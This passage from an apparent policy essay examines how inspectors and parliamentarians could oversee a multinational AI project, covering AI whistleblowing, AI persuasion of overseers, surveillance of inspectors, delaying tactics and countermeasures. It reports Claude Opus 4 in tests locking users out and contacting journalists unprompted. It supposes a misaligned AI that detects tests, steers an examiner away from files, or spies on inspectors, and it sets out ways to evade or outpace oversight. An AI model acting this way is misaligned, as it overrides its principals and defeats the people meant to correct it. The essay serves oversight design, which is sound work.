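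Some people will probably still work at the project, and it takes fewer of them to raise an alarm than to block an order by refusing it. One engineer cannot stop the director by refusing if the AI can do her job, but she can tell the panel what he ordered. If each person who sees an improper order has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 65 percent with ten people and only 19 percent with two. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chances would differ from these. The member states could still make a report more likely by requiring several people from different countries to see and approve any sensitive order, even if the AI could carry it out without them.

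### AI systems that report wrongdoing

AI systems could also raise the alarm. Forethought suggests that governments log all their use of AI and have suspicious behavior flagged automatically to a court or legislative committee. It argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they leave records of their work and reason in writing. Written reasoning would be less help to auditors if models learned to solve hard problems without it.

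Some models have already tried to report wrongdoing without anyone telling them to. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had done so in tests. When it found evidence of serious misconduct, had access to email or similar tools, and had instructions to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of their systems or wrote to journalists and law enforcement. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested a range of models on staged misconduct. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when they had a more complex task or a detailed procedure to follow. A director might therefore be able to prevent reports by giving the AI detailed procedures to follow.

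Models also report things they should not. In October 2025 Anthropic described tests in which models sometimes tried to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. It suggested that the models were responding to a familiar type of story rather than weighing the harm. Someone could exploit this by planting forged evidence against an innocent colleague. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems usually know less than people about their situation, which makes them easier to fool.

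At a million tasks a day, a monitoring system that wrongly flags one in a thousand would send the panel a thousand false alarms a day, twice as many records as its members can read. If the system examined only instructions from people, of which there are two thousand a day, the same error rate would produce two false alarms a day.

Letting the AI report staff would also reduce their privacy. Staff who know that it may report them might stop asking it sensitive questions, including whether something they are planning would be legal. Limiting reports to a narrow list of orders, such as an instruction to break into a member state's computers, would reduce both this problem and the number of mistaken reports.

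Anthropic's constitution tells Claude, at least for now, to all but rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization. The company's reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. An official channel would answer much of this objection, because the member states would decide in advance what the AI should report and to whom.

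Reports to the director would be useless if he had given the order being reported, and sending them to all twenty governments could spread the project's secrets. The member states could require every report to go to both the ombudsman and a few security-cleared members of the assembly committee, so that neither could quietly ignore it.

The director would also have to be unable to turn the reporting off, either by retraining the AI or by running a copy that doesn't report. Inspectors could test this by sending the AI an improper order, without warning the director, and checking whether a report arrived. The order would have to be convincing, because a misaligned AI that could recognize tests might report only those.

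## Whether AI could persuade inspectors and parliamentarians

When the inspectors and the committee receive a report of wrongdoing, they have to decide whether to believe it, and the director will give them reasons not to. He is entitled to do so, because a hearing should be able to clear an innocent director. But if his AI argues well enough to clear him even when he is guilty, the inspectors' independent judgement has failed, although nobody has bribed or threatened them. If the AI is misaligned, it may first need to persuade the director, who talks to it every day.

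Researchers have measured AI's persuasiveness mostly on members of the public, so their results may not apply directly to inspectors and parliamentarians, whose job is to be skeptical.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI models and people persuade others in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the data. In the first three experiments, each listener rated a proposed British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about a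 non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people from an online survey site and 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

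| Human persuaders | How far they moved listeners (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practiced against the AI, read its instructions, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and looked up what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was still 4 points below the AI's average.

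People can change an answer on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

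### Why the AI won

The elite debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words at a time, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

Speed apparently mattered because it let the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far listeners' views shifted. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, so false claims seem to have helped too.

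Listeners barely noticed the inaccuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether the other party had "lied or made things up", and compared their answers with the share of claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inspectors with the same weakness would trust a careless or dishonest director about as much as an accurate one.

It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Warning committee members that a long file isn't necessarily a strong case might help if this last explanation is right, but would probably do little if either of the others is.

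The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation either. The coached debaters were just as persuasive as the restricted AI, yet the study's figures imply that they made only about five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the AI made.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) confirms that AI persuades. In two experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots shifted opinion on an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video shifted it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, so people spent longer with the chatbots. The paper also gives another reason to be cautious about the explanation, because telling the models to rely on information made some more persuasive and others less. GPT-5 shifted opinion by about 20 points when simply told to persuade, but by only 11 when told to use information.

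Chen and colleagues also found that urging people to act, for example by phoning a representative, was strongly related to persuasion, while citing sources and numbers had no clear relation to it. They did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. Still, if a committee protected itself only against being overwhelmed with facts, the project's AI might persuade it in other ways.

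### Why a hearing resembles the laboratory

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, doubts that results like these will make as much difference in ordinary life as some people claim. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says the hard part is getting someone's attention. Ben Tappin, who worked on the experiments, has argued in a separate paper that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Reach can therefore matter more than skill in mass persuasion. In a June 2026 commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford similarly suggests that 14 minutes of sincere engagement may be much more than most people give to an opposing view.

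These are good reasons to doubt that AI will easily sway an electorate, but they are less reassuring about overseers. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently from the volunteers in their study. A voter can ignore a chatbot, but inspectors have a duty to read what the director sends, and committee members have to sit through his testimony.

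The effects of persuasion also fade, which matters more for elections than for hearings. In September 2026 the researchers asked listeners from the first three experiments to rate the policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that won people over in January could not count on their support in November, but a director who needs to win a single vote needs members to agree with him only until they cast their votes, and they may find the decision hard to undo later.

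### What might protect overseers

Overseers usually know more about the subject than the average survey participant, but knowing more about an issue protected listeners only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures measure the AI's lead over people, not its total effect, and they compare members of the public who knew different amounts about familiar policies. Even an expert inspector might know little that would help them judge how a superhuman AI reached its conclusions.

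Overseers have other advantages that the listeners in the experiments lacked. They have staff who can check what they hear, and time to think it over. The director's opponents will also be trying to persuade them. Parliamentarians belong to parties and come from countries with their own interests, so they may vote with their party or country whatever they privately believe. In the experiments, persuaders and listeners were strangers, so an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might still be less persuasive than a party leader or a longtime colleague.

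None of the experiments recruited legislators, judges or inspectors, and studies of AI trying to persuade such people seem to be rare. Older research without AI is mixed on how they respond to evidence. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret performance figures. The politicians' existing attitudes distorted their reading, and more evidence made the distortion worse. If overseers behave this way, giving a committee a large number of facts could entrench its existing view, whether hostile or friendly, instead of changing it.

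Other officials have proved open to persuasion. Jonas Hjort and colleagues told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). Those mayors' towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. The mayors who took this advice were right to do so.

Irrelevant information can also sway even people with training and experience. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked American federal magistrate judges how much compensation they would award in an invented injury case. Some of the judges first had to rule on a meritless claim that the case was worth less than $75,000. Those judges awarded 29 percent less on average than the others.

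### An illustration with a committee vote

In this invented example, the inspection panel finds that the director ordered the spying, and he asks the 25-member assembly committee to pass a motion clearing him. Six members support the motion and 19 oppose it, so he needs to convert seven opponents to reach a majority of 13. He persuades all 19 to discuss the matter privately with the project's AI.

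Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48 percent of listeners who opposed a policy at the start supported it after talking to an AI. The figure was 24 to 34 percent after talking to people, depending on the group of persuaders. At the AI's rate, about nine of the 19 opposed members would switch and the motion would pass by 15 votes to 10. At the human rates, five or six would switch and the motion would fail with 11 or 12 votes.

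These figures are averages, and the outcome would also depend on luck. If each member decided independently, the AI would win the director his majority 89 percent of the time, compared with 15 to 48 percent for human advocates. Good human advocates could therefore already clear a guilty director sometimes, and AI would make that much more likely.

The calculation almost certainly overstates the danger. In the experiment, listeners "switched" by giving a different answer on a private questionnaire, and some who started near the middle of the scale might have changed their answer anyway. Committee members vote in public and would have to explain a changed vote to their parties and governments. They would also have read the panel's report, and the panel could reply to the AI's arguments. Many would refuse a private conversation with the AI of an organization they were investigating.

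Members would also influence one another's decisions. A few who were persuaded might bring others with them, or a skeptical colleague might win them back. However, the project's AI would be far more capable than the models from 2025 and early 2026 used in the experiments, which could make it more persuasive. There is no good way to quantify the net effect of these differences.

If the director testifies in person, he loses part of the AI's advantage because he can speak only as fast as a person, even if the AI has written every word. The experiments suggest that he would then argue about as well as a coached champion debater, which is very good, but parliaments already deal with speakers that skilled. The AI's ability to produce more words than a person would matter more in written submissions, or if members could question it directly.

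### Whether persuasion follows the facts

Stafford thinks people should welcome the finding that AI persuades with facts. If persuasion requires evidence, what people can be persuaded of ultimately depends on what can reasonably be claimed about the world, which Stafford calls "good news for human reasonableness". In an earlier post, *Language models are persuasive* (2025), Stafford also says that people will stop trusting models that turn out to lie, and that people usually hear the other side too.

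This is not very reassuring, because the evidence suggests that AI can argue effectively for false conclusions as well as true ones. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, each model argued against the participant's view. The models shifted opinion by 17 to 26 percentage points when they argued for a policy and by 8 to 12 when they argued against one. These effects are hard to compare because the two groups of participants held different political views, but the same models persuaded people in both directions.

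Those were matters of opinion, on which both sides may have had a reasonable case. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with right answers. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy while a person or an AI tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The AI was more successful than the human persuaders in both directions. When it pushed quiz takers toward wrong answers, it cost them money, so wanting to be right did not protect them. However, the rules forbade them to look anything up, which an inspector can do.

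Lies may not be the main problem if AI tries to persuade inspectors and parliamentarians. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 people by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but that does not mean the false claims persuaded people. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. Stafford notes that telling the models to persuade people regardless of the truth did not make them more persuasive.

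A director may therefore have little to gain by making his AI lie. The AI can choose the true statements that help him most, and a superhuman AI would have very many to choose from. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Slanted advice made entirely of true statements doesn't fit neatly into either category.

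### AI that could convince anyone of anything

None of these experiments shows that AI can always persuade people. The models moved listeners by about 13 points out of 100, and roughly half of the people who started out opposed did not switch sides.

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 100 times as much compute would be about 3.2 points more persuasive, compared with a baseline of 10.6. Later training could matter as much. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which suggests that profiling overseers might help little. If these trends continued, superhuman AI would be a better advocate than any person, but most people could still resist it.

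The trends may not continue. They come from models that argue in broadly similar ways, and a far more capable AI might find methods that no current model uses. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive even current AI is, and that people understand this ability less well than AI's skill at mathematics or hacking. Linch counts deception, relationship-building and control over attention as forms of persuasion, and short text conversations about policy barely test these.

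The biggest gap in the evidence is probably about long relationships, because nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that evolution should have made people hard to sway in important ways through short encounters with parties they don't trust. But it also argues that friends and partners probably influence people much more, and that AI could have large effects if people spent a lot of time with it. An examiner stationed inside the project might use its AI every day to search files and summarize logs. After six months she might trust it as she would a helpful colleague, and it could then steer her away from a particular folder without a brilliant argument.

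Member states can do a good deal about the limited persuasion by AI that researchers have measured. No rule of procedure would protect against an AI that could convince anyone of anything, except perhaps one that kept people from hearing from it at all, but such an AI is conjectural.

### Making a hearing harder to sway

The experiments most directly support limits on length and pace, which removed the AI's lead over the best human persuaders. Courts already impose such limits. The US Supreme Court restricts each side's main brief to 13,000 words and normally its oral argument to half an hour. The unrestricted AI made roughly one checkable claim every 50 words, so a brief of that length would contain about 250. If each took an hour to check, a staff of five could check them all in 50 hours. A million-word submission would take the same staff about two years of full-time work.

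A word limit alone might lead the AI to pack claims more tightly. The restricted AI in the experiment made a claim roughly every 30 words. The committee could also cap the number of claims, and count everything anyone submits on the project's behalf. An innocent director with a complicated defense would then have less room to explain it, but members could let him apply for more space, as courts do.

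If listeners don't check the project's claims themselves, the committee's staff could do it for them. The project could file its claims in writing before the hearing, and staff could mark each one as confirmed, false or impossible to verify. Members would see these marks before they voted. If the director could introduce new claims at the hearing, he would save his least reliable ones until then, so the committee should disregard late additions or postpone the vote. Checking would catch false statements but not a misleading selection of true ones.

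An opposing advocate could supply what the director's side left out. She would have the same files and about as much time, and her job would be to make the best case against him. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has been able to call on outside lawyers for this purpose since Congress changed the law in 2015. An advocate opposing the director would probably need her own AI.

People argue less readily with a machine than with a person, so the committee also needs to make sure someone argues back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people in earlier pilot studies had described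 an AI's opinions as fixed, so arguing may have seemed pointless. The committee could insist that a person present the project's case and answer for it. It could also assign each member a few claims to challenge.

There is little direct evidence on how AI performs against a live opponent. *This House Debates AI* tested an older model, Llama 3.1, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters judged it the winner 51.2 percent of the time. A newer model would presumably do better, but the result suggests that an advantage in one-to-one conversation may shrink when an opponent can reply.

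The order of the speeches could also matter. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) that when people heard competing messages some time apart, most gave more weight to the latest one. The committee should therefore hear both sides on the same day and not let the director always speak last.

A delay between the hearing and the vote would let some of the AI's persuasive effect wear off, but probably not enough. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later follow-up, which used newer models, 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, typically after about ten months, far longer than a committee could wait. A delay of a week or two would still be useful, mainly because staff could check claims and the other side could reply. During that time, the project would have to stop lobbying members and suspend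 whatever the members were voting on, so that the director would not gain from postponements.

The inspectors could also test whether the director's presentation had swayed them. Two of the five could skip it, read only the checked claims and the evidence, and write down their conclusions before talking to the others. If the three who attended all wanted to clear him and the other two did not, the panel would have a reason to re-examine what had persuaded the three. With only five people, the split could easily be a coincidence, and the three might have learned something true. Even so, the panel could quickly ask them to point to the evidence that convinced them.

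These rules apply only to what the director says to the inspectors and the committee in a formal proceeding. His AI could also write to members' staff, party colleagues and local newspapers, and nobody would count the words or check the claims in those messages.

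## Surveillance of overseers and control of timing

The director of an organization with superhuman AI could use it to find out what oversight committee members and inspectors are planning. People under investigation spied on their investigators long before AI could help them. If the director knows which files the inspectors want next, he can prepare for the request, and if he knows when they will report, he can finish what he is doing before then.

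### Investigators under surveillance

In 2009 the CIA set up a computer network at one of its facilities so that US Senate investigators could read documents about its detention and interrogation of prisoners. The investigators had their own drives on the network. In early 2014 the CIA suspected them of obtaining an internal review it had not meant to share. Five CIA employees improperly accessed the drives or arranged for others to, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014). CIA security officers also ran a keyword search of the investigators' emails on the network and read some of them, unaware that the agency's director had ordered a halt.

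The search came to light because the CIA used it to accuse the investigators of a possible crime. The agency told the Senate committee's leaders what it had done and reported the investigators to the Justice Department. The inspector general found that the accusation was based on inaccurate information. The CIA's director defended the agency for months before apologizing, according to PBS's *Senate demands public accounting from John Brennan over CIA spying* (2014). The Justice Department prosecuted no one, and a CIA-convened board recommended no discipline. The inquiry survived; the committee had approved its report a year before the search and published a summary in December 2014.

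UN inspectors arrived in Iraq in 1991 to find and destroy banned weapons. Iraq's intelligence service ran more than 40 businesses, including hotels, restaurants and travel agencies, to collect information on foreign visitors, according to an official American investigation quoted by The Washington Times (2004). A British government dossier claimed that Iraq bugged every inspector's room and telephone during the later inspections of 2002 and 2003. The dossier offered no documents to support this claim, according to Fox News' *British Report Says Iraq Taps Phones and Rooms of Inspectors*.

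It is hard to separate the harm that surveillance did to the inspectors' work from the harm done by Iraq's lies. In a report attached to the United Nations' *Letter Dated 27 January 1999* (1999), the inspectors' commission admitted that Iraq had substantially misled it for four years and that it had to withdraw favorable conclusions. It found out after Hussein Kamal, who had run Iraq's military industries, fled the country in August 1995 and a large cache of documents surfaced. Iraq lost credibility as a result and, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned* by UNMOVIC, the commission's successor, then found it almost impossible to convince inspectors that it had nothing left to disclose.

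The European Parliament set up a committee in March 2022 to investigate governments' abuse of spyware such as Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner touching anything. *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak et al., 2026) found that somebody had used Pegasus on a member of that committee, the Greek journalist Stelios Kouloglou. The first known infection was in October 2022, shortly before he joined a fact-finding visit to Greece and Cyprus, and the second was in March 2023, while members were debating their final report. The attacker could have read drafts and private messages. On the day of the first infection, a journalist who had testified to the committee visited Kouloglou in the hospital, and the phone could have picked up their conversation.

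Apple sent Kouloglou three warnings, but he does not recall receiving them. He did not have his phone examined until May 2026, three years after the committee adopted its report. Scott-Railton and colleagues could not identify the government responsible and found no sign that it was Greece's, so the attacker may not have been anyone the committee was investigating. Kouloglou blames the Greek government and plans to sue Pegasus's maker, according to The Record's *Spyware found on phone of European Parliament member probing it*. Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* that the European Commission has still not proposed the law against spyware abuse that the committee requested.

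The Hungarian case is a clearer example of a government watching the people investigating its affairs, although the evidence comes mostly from unnamed sources. Between 2015 and 2017, investigators from the EU's anti-fraud office made four trips to Hungary to examine street-lighting contracts won by a company that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's son-in-law had partly owned. Hungarian foreign intelligence tapped their calls, followed them and secretly recorded their meetings, according to Direkt36's *EU Investigators Probing Orbán's Son-in-Law Surveilled, Sparking Intelligence Agency Infighting* (2024). The investigators noticed, and sometimes let their followers know by the way they moved around. They still found many irregularities and recommended that Hungary repay €40 million.

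The details emerged because intelligence officers and politicians talked to journalists. In 2018 a team drawn mostly from agencies under a rival minister spent weeks searching the intelligence service's headquarters, partly for records of this surveillance, and found very little. Officers had reported sensitive findings to politicians on unregistered sheets they called "white paper". Direkt36's sources knew of nobody held accountable. Orbán's press chief dismissed the story as fake news, according to UNN's *Hungarian intelligence secretly followed EU officials*.

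The American, European and Hungarian inquiries all reached critical conclusions anyway. Inspections in Iraq also achieved more than the four lost years suggest. UNMOVIC, which was judging its own kind of work, concludes that the inspections deterred Iraq from restarting banned programs, and says senior Iraqis confirmed this. Surveillance therefore doesn't necessarily defeat an inquiry. One reason may be that people have to listen to the recordings, work out what matters and act on it before the investigators move on.

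### What AI adds to surveillance

Suppose the Joint AI Project's three oversight bodies have 100 members and staff in total, each of whom spends four hours a day in conversation. Listening to all of it would take 50 people working eight-hour days, any of whom might talk to a journalist. An AI could do the same work without human listeners. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, each able to do at least a month's thinking in a day. The director's surveillance would then be limited only by which conversations he could access.

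With that much attention available, trivial details become useful. A hotel booking, a visa application and a question to an archivist might together reveal where the inspectors are going next. Some of this information is public, so the director could collect it without hacking anyone.

Suppose the project has 20 sites and the inspectors visit five each quarter. If a director hides something at one site and cannot predict which five they will visit, the inspectors have a 25 percent chance of visiting that site. If the AI correctly predicts four of the five, he can choose among the other 16 sites, and the chance falls to one in 16, or about 6 percent.

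AI would also make it easier to find people's weaknesses. Intelligence services have long looked for debts, affairs and grievances, but only in people who seemed worth the effort. An AI could study all 31 members of the three bodies, along with their staff and families. Kouloglou told The Record that his phone held 15 years of photos and messages, some of them exchanged with prime ministers. Without blackmailing anyone, the director could learn that one inspector wants to retire and another is worried about money, and arrange for a friendly institution to offer the second a well-paid job.

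This surveillance has limits, because an AI cannot overhear a decision nobody has made yet, and its profiles of people may be wrong. Using the information can also reveal the surveillance, as happened when the budget negotiator noticed that the director kept anticipating her government's position. But surveillance might not require a director's order, since a misaligned AI would have its own reasons to watch the inspectors and might already be running the network they use.

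### Outmaneuvering overseers lawfully

A director can delay scrutiny without spying on his overseers. If the assembly committee meets twice a year and the project drafts the agenda, he can fill both meetings with business that is genuine and urgent but harmless to him. A question that members don't reach in March then waits until September.

He can also contest every request for information. In April 2019 a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer. The White House told him not to testify, the committee sued, and he gave evidence in June 2021, after the president he had served left office. Contesting a request takes lawyers' time, which has discouraged people from contesting all of them. With AI, the project could produce a well-argued objection to each of the panel's requests in minutes. If the panel made 40 requests a quarter, the project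 contested them all, and a tribunal with human judges could decide ten a quarter, 120 would be waiting after a year. The member states could avoid this by requiring the project to hand over each document first and argue afterwards about whether the panel may use it.

A vague mandate gives a director more to argue about. UN inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere at any time, but they also had to respect Iraq's sovereignty, which Iraq invoked to challenge visits to "sensitive" sites and presidential buildings. Iraq also claimed that some of the documents they wanted were irrelevant. In August 1998 it demanded that they either prove it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNMOVIC recommends making a mandate as specific as possible and adjusting it when circumstances change.

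The organization could also try to influence appointments to the inspection panel. An AI that had read everything the candidates had written might be able to predict which of them would be slowest to suspect wrongdoing. The director could then praise that candidate to friendly governments, which would look like ordinary lobbying.

The member states may be the easiest target. On a board of 20 governments, ten can prevent a majority. The director could win over ten by offering each what the AI predicted it would want most, such as early access to medical research or the promise of a new data center. UNMOVIC lists unity among the Security Council's permanent members as a prerequisite for effective inspections, because Iraq tried to exploit every split between them. Iraq had to guess what would divide other governments, and an AI might be much better at working that out.

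### When the report arrives too late

A project can sometimes escape oversight by working quickly. Suppose inspectors visit the Joint AI Project once a quarter and report six weeks later, while the project's AI does in three months the research that used to take a year. How long the inspectors take to report a change depends on when the project makes it.

| When the project makes the change | Weeks until the panel reports on it | Progress by then, in weeks at the old pace |
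|---|---|---|
| Just before a visit | 6 | 24 |
| Midway between visits | 12.5 | 50 |
| Just after a visit | 19 | 76 |

On average, then, the panel's report is nearly a year of research out of date. If the governing board meets once a quarter, it may not discuss the report for another 13 weeks, during which the project would do another year of research. At a twofold speed-up, close to METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic, the project would make half as much progress during these delays.

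Some findings go out of date faster than others. If the panel reports that a model behaved dangerously in tests, the project may have replaced that model already, and the director can truthfully say that the finding no longer applies. Proof that he ordered staff to spy on a member state remains relevant. Slow inspectors are therefore more likely to miss a misaligned AI than to let an abusive director go unpunished. But a late report can still fail to prevent the harm. By the time the panel established that the director had read the negotiator's messages, the budget talks would probably be over.

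A fixed schedule also gives the director a safe period. If he needs two weeks for something forbidden, he can start the day after a visit, knowing he will finish before the inspectors return. If they instead came on random days, with a 1 in 91 chance each day, they would still visit about once a quarter, but he would face a 14 percent chance of a visit during those two weeks.

Having examiners on site would remove the wait for a visit, but the report would still take six weeks to write. The panel could send the board a brief warning within a week of finding something serious, and the full report later. Early warnings would sometimes be wrong, and the director would remind the board of each mistake.

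### Keeping the inspectors' plans secret

Inspectors can keep anyone from stealing their plans by waiting until the last moment to make them. They could roll dice on the morning of each visit to choose the site, and draw the team by lot from a larger pool. Even the best AI cannot predict a fair die. But inspectors would have to mix random visits with targeted ones, because they also need to follow up complaints. Drawing the team by lot makes it harder to know whom to influence, though an AI could profile everyone in the pool.

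A surprise inspection helps only if the inspectors can keep what they find. Frontline's *What It Took* reports that a UN team in Iraq arrived without notice in September 1997 and got documents away before officials could take them back. In July 1998 another team found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so it might still have had those bombs. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and had not returned it six months later, despite demands from the Security Council. An inspector at the Joint AI Project should therefore be able to send copies straight to a computer outside the director's control.

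The CIA case is a good reason for overseers to have their own computers. METR's staff at Anthropic work on laptops that the company gave them. An organization that supplies the equipment can usually read the notes kept on it, though that doesn't mean Anthropic does. Five inspectors could not build a secure system alone, so the member states would have to pay for one. Even then, a superhuman AI might find flaws in it that human experts had missed.

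Some of the safest ways to avoid surveillance are old. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, said that staff carried their instructions by hand (MacAskill, in *Blix I Was a Target Too*). One European official took a phone from the 2000s to meetings in Hungary, and his hosts kept asking why he hadn't brought a smartphone. But couriers and paper slow inspectors down, and inspectors are already too slow to keep up with an AI project. They could use these precautions only for a few secrets, such as the names of sources and the sites of targeted visits.

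Overseers' phones also need regular checks. In 2024 a routine check found traces of hacking on two phones used by members and staff of the European Parliament's defense subcommittee, according to The Record's *European Parliament defense subcommittee phones show 'traces' of hacking*. The Parliament offers all its members this optional screening, but Scott-Railton and colleagues think too few use it. The project's treaty could make screening compulsory. The screening would need to cover assistants and relatives too, because spies targeted two Catalan members of the European Parliament through the people around them.

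Professional spy-catchers could help, but most work for governments with interests of their own. In January 2003 an American official said that the United States was helping the UN inspectors resist Iraqi infiltration, according to a CNN (2003) transcript. Four years earlier, Time had covered leaks suggesting that American spies had used the previous UN inspectors as cover to gather intelligence for attacks on Iraq. Blix suspected that one of his supposed allies had bugged him. The Joint AI Project's panel could ask several member states for help so that none of them controlled its security, but each additional state could also learn the panel's secrets.

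### Freezing activity during an inquiry

Courts sometimes order people to stop an activity until a case is over. In July 2017 the EU's top court told Poland to stop felling trees in the ancient Białowieża Forest while it considered whether the logging was legal. A ruling the following year would have been little use if the trees had already been cut down. Poland kept logging, saying it was protecting public safety, and in November the court threatened it with a fine of at least €100,000 a day.

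The inspection panel could have a similar power over the Joint AI Project. Preserving evidence would place little burden on the project. As soon as the panel accepted a complaint, the project would have to stop deleting the relevant logs and give a neutral custodian copies of the model weights involved. Inspectors could then test a model even after the project had replaced it. The custodian would have to guard the weights closely, since anyone who stole them could run the model.

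Suspending the work itself would set the project back much further. A six-week halt to the whole project would lose as much research as used to take 24 weeks, and a rival government could trigger one with a false complaint. The panel should therefore be able to suspend only the activity in dispute, for perhaps 30 days unless a tribunal extends the order. In the negotiator's case, the panel could bar the project from using AI in the budget talks while everything else continued.

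A suspension also gives the director a reason to answer quickly. While his work continues, he benefits from each week spent arguing about documents, but once it stops, the argument delays his work. The panel could then be tempted to prolong the suspension to force concessions, which is another reason for a time limit. The suspension would not help if the project ignored the order and the panel could not tell that the work was continuing.

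### Whether such conduct comes out anyway

All four cases became public, and three of the inquiries reached critical conclusions while being spied on, which could be a reason to worry less about surveillance. But nobody can count the cases that stayed secret. Scott-Railton and colleagues warn that there is no way to know whether other members of the spyware committee were infected without screening everyone.

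The exposures also depended on people and mistakes that an AI project might lack. Hussein Kamal fled, Hungarian officers talked to reporters, and the CIA revealed its own search while accusing somebody else. A project where AI has replaced most of the staff would have fewer people who could defect, talk or blunder. Investigators discovered the Pegasus infections from traces on Kouloglou's phone, and one clue was an email address the attackers had used before, a mistake that a superhuman AI might not make.

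A joint international project, however, would have many rivals watching it. In Hungary two ministries distrusted each other, whereas the Joint AI Project would answer to 20 governments, most with their own intelligence services. If several of them also had strong AI, they could search their officials' phones for traces that no human expert would spot. Exposure therefore seems fairly likely if the project's AI is superhuman but others have something close to it, and much less likely if the project's AI is decisive.

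Exposure often comes late as well. The CIA's search came out within weeks, but Iraq misled its inspectors for about four years before Hussein Kamal fled. More than three years passed before anyone discovered the infections on Kouloglou's phone, and at least seven before details of the Hungarian operation became public. The prospect of disgrace in seven years might deter a director who expects to answer to somebody then, but it would do little to deter one who expects to have decisive AI by then.

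## What AI could do for the overseers

Overseers might discover abuses much sooner if they had their own AI. The Joint AI Project's five inspectors don't have time to read everything its AI produces, and they often lack the expertise to understand it. AI could search the project's complete records for them, argue against the director's account, and examine material too secret for people to see. This assumes that the overseers' AI is competent and works for them alone, which the director may try to prevent.

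### Searching every record

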